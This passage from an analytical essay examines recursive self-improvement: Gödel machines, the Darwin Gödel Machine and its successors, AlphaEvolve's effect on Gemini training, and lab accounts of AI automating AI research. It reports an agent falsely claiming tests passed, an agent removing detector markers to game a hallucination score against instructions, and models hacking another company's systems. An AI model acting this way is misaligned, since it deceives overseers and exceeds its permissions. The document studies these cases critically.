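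Researchers seem to have reached a similar conclusion through trial and error. Chen and colleagues report that new systems for revising a model's answers almost always rely on an outside signal, such as running code or looking up documents, and that papers in which a model corrects itself unaided have become rare. They call this a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

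## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving program around a formal proof checker, the kind of evaluator that Chen and colleagues rank as most reliable. His Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines*, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Nobody has built a practical one. The self-modifying coding agents of 2025 and 2026 follow the same idea, but they require only that a change do well in a test, a much weaker standard than proof.

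### The proof requirement

A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and a utility function, which is a formula for how good any outcome is. One part of the program works on ordinary problems. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it would increase utility. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may contain a different proof searcher, so the machine can also improve how it looks for improvements.

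Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, argues that every such rewrite is globally optimal, because the proof must show that switching now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. This guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function. It doesn't ensure that the machine will ever find a proof, and a machine that finds none will run its original program forever.

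Programmers improve software all the time without proving that their changes help, and for a program built around a language model, such a proof is out of reach. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's model was trained. Nobody can write axioms that predict which will happen, but it is easy to add the tool and see whether it helps.

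### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Gödel Agent could change its own code while running, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The later Darwin Gödel Machine added an archive of past versions. It starts with a single agent, a simple scaffold around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration has five steps.

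1. The system chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, producing a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents may go on to a larger set.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

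The choice of parent is random but weighted. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as an agent that solves 20% and has none.

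This lets the system pursue a change that doesn't improve performance immediately. The best agent from the main run had ancestors from iterations 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### From 20% to 50%

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%, and the run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the system used during the run. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

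The agents made sensible changes to their own code that let them view a few lines of a file instead of all of it and replace one piece of text without overwriting the rest. They also began making several attempts at a task and asking a model to pick the best. For recursive self-improvement, it matters whether these changes also made the agents better at modifying themselves.

### Taking out the self-improvement

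Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the original agent made every modification, though it could modify the code of any agent in the archive. A second version kept self-modification but removed the archive, so each new agent built on the latest working one. A third, "greedy" version always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
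|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the original agent made all the modifications, the SWE-bench score reached 39%. Letting its improved descendants make modifications too added another 11 points, a little over a third of the total gain. On Polyglot, this added 10 of the 24 points gained. The improved agents also produced fewer broken agents. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the modifications.

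This is good evidence that better agents were better at improving agents, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 28% is unlikely to be bad luck. The SWE-bench gap is less certain. If both scores come from 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and no repeats of that run have been reported.

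The versions also ran for the same number of iterations but on different budgets. The full SWE-bench run cost $22,000, while the run with the original agent as modifier cost about $10,000, partly because better agents tend to use their models more. The cheaper run's gains tapered off early, so more money might not have helped it much. Still, the experiment did not control for computing power, which is an outside input.

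The agents became better at carrying out proposed changes to their own code, but this was the only part of the improvement process that could get better. In every version, o1 decided what to change, following instructions that people had written.

### The parts that stayed the same

The system could not edit its base model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and storing children. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the base model for future work because it was expensive.

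In the Polyglot experiment, replacing the base model improved the score about as much as self-modification did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet modified the agents, but OpenAI's smaller o3-mini attempted the tasks. When the researchers gave the tasks to Claude instead, the original agent scored 32.0% on the full benchmark, slightly more than the 30.7% that o3-mini reached after 80 iterations of self-modification.

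The improved Polyglot scaffold raised the score of the stronger model, Claude, only from 32.0% to 33.3%. The SWE-bench scaffold transferred much better, scoring 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. Zhang and colleagues conclude from both results that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot figures barely support that.

### A perfect score on the hallucination test

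In another experiment, the researchers tried to use the system to fix a fault in the agents. Claude sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything, when the record of its work became very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. A model that invented a call tended to imitate the markers too, so finding them in the model's own text showed that the call was fake. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding invented calls and using its tools.

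After 150 iterations, one agent had legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting tool calls from the text when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could not find them without the markers.

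The agents could neither see nor edit the detector, but it relied on records written by code they could edit. Making part of the program uneditable, as Lenat did to stop EURISKO's self-crediting rule, would therefore not have been enough. An evaluator needs both protected code and evidence the system can't alter. Hiding the detector helped somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues saw more of this behaviour when agents could read it.

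The main SWE-bench run also had a possible loophole. When o1 proposed improvements, it could see the benchmark's private tests, so it might have passed on answers to particular tasks. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. A better reason to trust the result is that the best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, though it was developed without Polyglot.

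### Judging agents by their descendants

An agent's own score is an imperfect predictor of how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore chooses parents by the combined results of each agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 80, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 50 of 80. A has the higher score, but the system will usually choose B because B and its descendants have solved 58 of 100 tasks, compared with 32 for A and its descendants.

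The choice includes some randomness, to allow for families that have not attempted many tasks. For a family with *s* successes and *f* failures, the system draws a number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + *s*), κ(1 + *f*))

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The setting κ controls how widely the draws vary. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a summary of a theorem by Wang and colleagues, that under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this family measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system only has an estimate from a limited number of tests.

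*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but changed the evidence behind each edit. The earlier systems usually worked from one failed attempt. This one can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. For example, if a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold and one is faulty, a random guess has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If the same fault causes a second task to fail, and the two tasks share only three parts, the chance rises to 33%.

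This system improved from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot while its base model, the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, stayed the same. The resulting scaffold scored 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These gains are much larger than the Darwin Gödel Machine's and leave little room for further improvement on Polyglot. But researchers, rather than the agents, invented the better methods of improvement, the family measure and the comparisons.

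### An improver that can change itself

Two of the Darwin Gödel Machine's inventors also worked on *Hyperagents*, which lets the system edit more of its improvement procedure. Each agent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. No separate model with fixed instructions decides what should change.

The researchers ran the system for 100 iterations on two tasks: predicting whether AI conferences had accepted particular papers, and writing the reward functions used to train a simulated robot. The score for predicting acceptances rose from 0 to 0.71, but this overstates the improvement because the original agent scored 0 for not giving answers in the required format. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The robotics score rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

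Some agents started keeping records that helped with later modifications. In one run, a version accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent recorded that the previous change had overcorrected for harshness, and planned to set clearer grounds for rejection.

The most informative experiment tested whether this skill carried over to a new job, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The researchers took agents from the first two jobs, froze their meta agents, and gave each one 50 iterations to produce a better grader. They also transferred the two parts separately to find out which one mattered. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs, where 1 is a rise from no correct grades to all correct.

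| Transferred from the earlier jobs | Gain on mathematics grading |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

The third row comes close to the fair comparison that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found to be rare. The original and later meta agents began with the same task agent and had the same number of iterations. The worst result with a later meta agent was 0.55, and the best with the original was 0.13. The later meta agents were much better at improving a system they had not worked on before.

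The starting score was again 0 because of the answer format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The original meta agent usually failed to fix even that in 50 attempts. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers matched the number of iterations but not the computing power, so a later meta agent could use its model more within each iteration.

Agents from a version of the original Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the first two jobs showed no such transfer, with a median gain of 0 on mathematics grading. Skill at improving therefore carried over only when the system could edit the part that decided what to improve.

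People still chose the tasks and the evaluator. In a smaller experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was random at first. They rediscovered standard ways of balancing good candidates against untried ones. The average test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the researchers' rule, but these differences could have been due to chance.

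Other projects make different parts editable. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its evaluators alongside its agents but holds the goal stable for a period at a time. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves its exploration strategy by replaying past discoveries, while its underlying coding agent stays the same.

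### Whether the gains shrank

*Hyperagents* reports that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. In its mathematics experiments, skill transferred from earlier jobs gave agents a faster start but little or no lasting advantage. A frozen meta agent from those jobs reached a score of 0.63 in 50 iterations. In separate runs of 200 iterations, transferred agents that could keep improving their own methods reached only 0.64. Agents that started from scratch reached 0.61 in the same number of iterations, which was not significantly different.

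The system also made only small gains when it started from a good grader designed by people, raising accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The researchers suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may have caused the plateau, and they do not claim to have shown unbounded or accelerating improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run was too short to show where it would have levelled off. Its best agent descended from one created in iteration 56, so the system was still finding improvements in the last third of the run. That agent's lineage included at least three rounds of self-modification, which contradicts El Louadi's claim that every such experiment levelled off after one or two cycles.

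None of these experiments gives a reliable feedback ratio. The scores along the Darwin Gödel Machine's best line sometimes fell, and they measure programming rather than skill at improvement. The *Hyperagents* transfer test does measure skill at improvement, but it compares only an original improver with a later one, so it gives only one gain. To find out whether a second gain was larger or smaller than the first, researchers could freeze the meta agent at several points in a run and test each version on the same new job with the same computing budget.

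## AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

The self-modifying agents of 2025 and 2026 could rewrite their scaffolds but not their base models. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini language models, can't edit those models either, but it has made them slightly cheaper to train by improving a program used in their training. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (14 May 2025), describes an agent that designs algorithms by combining language models with automated evaluators.

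### How the search works

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The initial program can be very crude. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that follows.

1. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database, along with some other good ones as inspiration.
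2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes, usually as passages of code to find and replace.
4. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it. Easy tests can come first, so that bad candidates waste little computing time.
5. The new program goes into the database and may become the starting point for later changes.

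The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two models, a fast one for many ideas and a slower, more capable one for occasional better ones. Its database keeps a variety of programs as well as the current best, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

Novikov and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it. AlphaEvolve did worse when every proposal started from the same initial program, or when it used only a single small model. The second result matters for recursion because it suggests that improving Gemini improves AlphaEvolve. Gemini can also write some of the instructions in the prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these alongside the programs. Results were worse without this feature too, so the search improves a small part of its own method as it runs.

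For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution, each starting from the best solution so far. The early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and the later ones were good at fine-tuning a nearly optimal solution. Haase had argued that a discovery program would need to revise its heuristics in this way as its work progressed.

### The results that feed back into AI

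AlphaEvolve contributed most directly to the training of its own Gemini models by speeding up a kernel, a short program written for a particular type of chip, that multiplies matrices during training. The kernel divides a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one by timing candidates on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The rule it found made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. DeepMind had collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users and kept half of them out of the search to test the rule on.

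AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required. The faster kernel came from dividing the same arithmetic into better-sized pieces, not from this discovery.

A second result concerns the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processing capacity sits idle. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a new job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

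−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the scheduler favours machines with higher scores. If the job would take half of each resource, the score is −3. If it would take 20% of the processing capacity and 80% of the memory, the score is −5.25, because the job would leave plenty of processing capacity with little memory to go with it. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. This is a single step up, since leaving the rule in place for another year doesn't recover another 0.7%, and only some of that capacity goes to AI.

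AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve may have made no difference to the finished chip. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, the central computation in most language models, by 32%. That kernel belonged to a model already in use, so the gain would speed up running the model rather than training it.

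### Following the 1% into the next model

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cut its running time by 19% and Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken about 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5%. To keep improving Gemini's training for long, AlphaEvolve has to move on to other parts of the process.

Suppose a model takes 100 days to train, and the faster kernel reduces this to 99. For a feedback ratio of 1, the next cycle would have to save another 1%, bringing the time down to 98.01 days. But a second saving of that size would not by itself show feedback, because the same engineers could have found it by running the old AlphaEvolve on a different kernel. To measure the feedback, we should count only the part of the second saving that the first one caused.

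If Google uses the saved day to train the next model for longer, that model gets about 1% more computation. If AlphaEvolve would have found another 1% saving with the old model, and its savings grow in proportion to its model's training computation, it will now find a saving of 1.01%. The first saving has therefore added 0.01 percentage points to the second, a hundredth of its own size, so the feedback ratio under these assumptions is 0.01. For the ratio to reach 1, the extra 1% of computation would have to double AlphaEvolve's next saving, from 1% to 2%.

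The table shows what happens if each saving goes on to cause another in the same ratio.

| Second saving caused by the first 1% | Feedback ratio | Total cut in training time if the chain never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 0.9% | 0.9 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | approaches 100% |

Growth in the bottom row has no limit, because the same computers could train more and more models, but it would be slow. If each cycle took six months and cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 cycles, or more than 34 years.

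The proportional rule is an assumption, and it may overstate the gain, since model performance usually rises slowly with computation. With the scaling exponent that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, about 0.05, 1% more computation lowers a model's loss by only 0.05%. The ratio also depends on the size of the first saving, and the feedback is weak here largely because that saving was only 1%. If AlphaEvolve halved the training time, the next model would get twice the computation, and the same rule would double the next gain, giving a ratio of 1.

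This calculation leaves out the engineers' time, which may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments. If the engineers used the saved time to find further improvements to Gemini's training, the first cycle helped the second in a way that the 1% doesn't include. DeepMind has not measured this contribution.

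### What people supplied

DeepMind's researchers decided what AlphaEvolve should work on. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov said that they try to identify critical pieces where a speedup will have the greatest impact. The kernel was one of these. People also built the evaluators, including a simulator that replays past workloads from Google's data centres. After the search, people checked the results and decided whether to deploy them.

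The researchers chose problems where a bad proposal could do little harm. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found capable of running a job, and the tiling rule cannot change the result of a multiplication, so AlphaEvolve could not improve its score by getting the arithmetic wrong. The attention kernel was riskier because AlphaEvolve edited its code directly. An automatic check compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

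Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part of using AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only by seeing the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the user typically provides the evaluator.

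AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, with the same division of labour. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that customers supply the starting program and the evaluator, and deploy the result themselves. A director at the software company JetBrains told them that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

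*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that the feedback loop "has already begun", but that people have to coordinate the improvements at each step. Both are accurate, because the loop involves Google as a whole and would stop if the staff stopped choosing problems and approving changes.

### How long a cycle takes

A full cycle takes much longer than the search. After AlphaEvolve finds a better kernel, engineers have to test and deploy it, Google has to train a new Gemini model with it, and AlphaEvolve has to switch to that model. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as "moderate" and the feedback loops for improving the next AlphaEvolve as "on the order of months".

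Faster searches would therefore shorten the cycle very little. If the search takes 5 days of a 150-day cycle, an instant search would save about 3% of the time. The full cycle is Ord's generation time, and most of it is spent on work that AlphaEvolve doesn't do.

Novikov and colleagues don't say whether any of the models they used had been trained with the faster kernel. If none had, the loop was not yet complete in May 2025. But the kernel was already in production by then, and AlphaEvolve still ran on Gemini when it went on general sale 14 months later. Unless Google ran it only on models trained before the kernel was introduced, the loop has been completed at least once.

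### Results since the first paper

Google later used AlphaEvolve more widely across its infrastructure. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers in December, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reviewed the system's first year the following May. By then Google was regularly using it to help design the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve had found better rules for what a computer should keep in its cache, its fastest memory, which had previously taken people months. It had also reduced the extra data written by Google's Spanner database by 20% and suggested compiler strategies that cut the storage software takes up by nearly 9%.

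Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, says in the review that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit so efficient and counterintuitive that Google built it into its next TPUs. He calls this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The loop is the same as in earlier chip design, except that the software now proposes some of the ideas. The review gives no figure for how much the circuit improved the chip.

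It also gives no second figure for Gemini's training time, which is needed to compare one cycle with the next. The public record therefore contains one measured gain and no feedback ratio. More uses of AlphaEvolve don't provide that ratio, because a database that writes less data doesn't necessarily improve the next Gemini.

AlphaEvolve produced much larger training gains outside Google than the 1% for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had left less room for improvement. Google DeepMind reports that Schrödinger, which simulates molecules for drug discovery and materials design, used AlphaEvolve to train some of its simulation models roughly four times as fast. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. These gains didn't feed back into AlphaEvolve, because neither company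 was training the models it runs on.

### Whether this is ordinary optimisation

These results are consistent with AlphaEvolve being just a good optimiser. Novikov and colleagues call it a "superoptimization agent", an agent that repeatedly runs a program and looks for better versions of it, and they trace this idea to the 1980s. Nobody described the earlier superoptimisers as the start of an intelligence explosion. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability, and a better tile size doesn't make Gemini better at designing algorithms. To pass Yampolskiy's test, AlphaEvolve would have to improve its own ability to make improvements.

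Speeding up Gemini's training frees computing power that can be used to produce a better Gemini, and therefore a better AlphaEvolve, whereas speeding up a payroll program doesn't improve the optimiser that did it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts this kind of work as recursive self-improvement in its narrowest sense, in which AI systems produce better code and designs for the next generation of AI. Ord cites earlier examples of AI partly automating AI research, including a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods of training neural networks.

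There is some evidence for each step. DeepMind measured the saving in training time, models generally improve with more computation, and AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small model. But the difference between that small model and the full system was much larger than any that 1% more computation could produce. No published experiment has traced the effect through all three steps.

AlphaEvolve is still a strong counterexample to the claim that recursion has never occurred. El Louadi's table lists recursive self-improvement as unobserved, which is hard to defend when a system in production has helped train its own successors. AlphaEvolve doesn't refute his narrower claim, because a single measured gain of 1% doesn't show sustained improvement, and people set the goals and approved the changes.

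Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct form of feedback, training the next base models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help. This could make the models better at designing algorithms, not just cheaper to train. The researchers call this a natural next step, but Google DeepMind's review a year later reports no results from it.

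## AI doing AI research at the laboratories, 2025 to 2026

AlphaEvolve sped up one part of Gemini's training. Anthropic describes a much wider role for its own models, saying they write most of the company's code and run many of its experiments. If this is accurate, it is the strongest evidence that El Louadi's claim is out of date.

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can see this work only through what the laboratories publish, and their survey uses Anthropic's account to frame its questions rather than as evidence. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of the report.

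Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says it has not reached that point. Under the broader definition that includes successors, a laboratory can qualify as recursively self-improving while people still run it.

### Who writes the code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The count covers only the lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The rest include code that other software generates automatically, so people wrote only part of the remainder.

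The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, also objects to code counts as evidence of progress. On GitHub, the site where most of the world's software is built, programmers made about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. Few people would conclude from this 14-fold increase in the rate of commits that programmers were getting 14 times as much done.

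The 80% share doesn't measure how much human work Claude replaced, either. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of an output eight times as large, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. On those numbers, nearly all of Claude's code added to what engineers had been producing.

Anthropic says Claude's code is good. Many of its staff think the code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. A separate Claude model judges whether each coding session succeeded without the user correcting the agent. By that measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such task, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

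That example bears directly on recursion, because a laboratory that fixes its training jobs sooner can train the next model sooner. Other examples have no such direct connection. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's public service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic presents it as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes didn't shorten the development of the next Claude by four years.

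### Fourfold, then twelvefold

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers on how much AI helps them. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest Claude model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

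In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

"Productive" can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where nobody had AI help but all technical employees worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. An engineer who finishes four times as many programs but still waits for the same experiments and attends the same meetings has gained much less.

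Self-reported productivity gains have kept rising. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR in autumn 2026 that they were about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. The successive figures of 4, 6 and 12 are not a reliable basis for calculating a feedback ratio above 1, because the first is a median from a poll and the last is an average from interviews and informal Slack polls. The staff also can't observe how much they would have done without AI.

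### Tests of research skill

Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

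The result comes from a clock and a set of checks, which makes it more trustworthy than a model's opinion of its own work. Each model starts from the same code, so the comparison between models is fair. Measured in doublings, the human result is 2, and the models' results rose from 1.6 to 5.7 in under a year.

Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be taken as a speed-up in real training. The same caution applied to the Lisp compiler's 40-fold gain. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, working on code that Google's engineers had already tuned. The test therefore shows a large gain in a skill that the improvement loop uses, but it doesn't show how much faster the loop runs.

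It also fixes the goal in advance. For a more open-ended trial, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score runs from a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, to a ceiling, the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

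Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. The agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working 40 hours each would have spent a tenth of that time, so the result doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters most for recursion because only an improvement that works on the next Claude can contribute to it.

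Anthropic has also tried to measure its models' judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments in real sessions where a colleague had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

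Those moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked ones where the person had made a mistake. In another 127 moments, where the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64% and 20% would win about 42% overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is only about twice its standard error, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The rise suggests that the models improved, but it doesn't show that Claude is a better judge of research directions than Anthropic's staff.

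### The share that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

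| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL4, Claude leads | 26%, up from less than 1% in February |
| AL3 or above, Claude at least collaborates | more than 90% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | none in any area measured |

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A consistent error in the ratings could make the index too high or too low without causing its rise since February. But if newer models give the same AI work higher ratings, part of the rise could also be an artefact.

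The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If that 26% used to take 26% of people's time and now took none, the same staff would finish the whole workload about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). That estimate is too high for the led tasks, which people still supervise, and it leaves out any time saved on the much larger share where Claude collaborates. The index is good evidence that people are delegating more of the loop, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* notes that Anthropic did not make clear how close it thinks it is to closing the loop.

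OpenAI has made similar claims but published fewer measurements. In February 2026 it said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had helped to create itself. If early versions of the model helped to train and test the final one, as that statement implies, this is a loop in the same sense as Anthropic's. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI, in its update on automating research, also disclosed that it had paused some of its training after its models hacked another company's systems.

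### Research without people in the loop

The laboratories' figures mostly describe people and models working together. Two experiments tested what agents could do with less help.

A-Evolve-Training gave agents control of post-training, the stage that shapes a language model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The system ran four rounds on a model with 30 billion parameters, without human involvement, and scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could edit only its scaffold, it changed a neural network's weights.

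The result shows that agents can run a sequence of training experiments and almost match the best people on a task with a clear score. It is weaker evidence of recursion, because a high score doesn't establish that the newly trained model can take over the research and do it better, as recursion requires.

In the other experiment, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering and wrote their own papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

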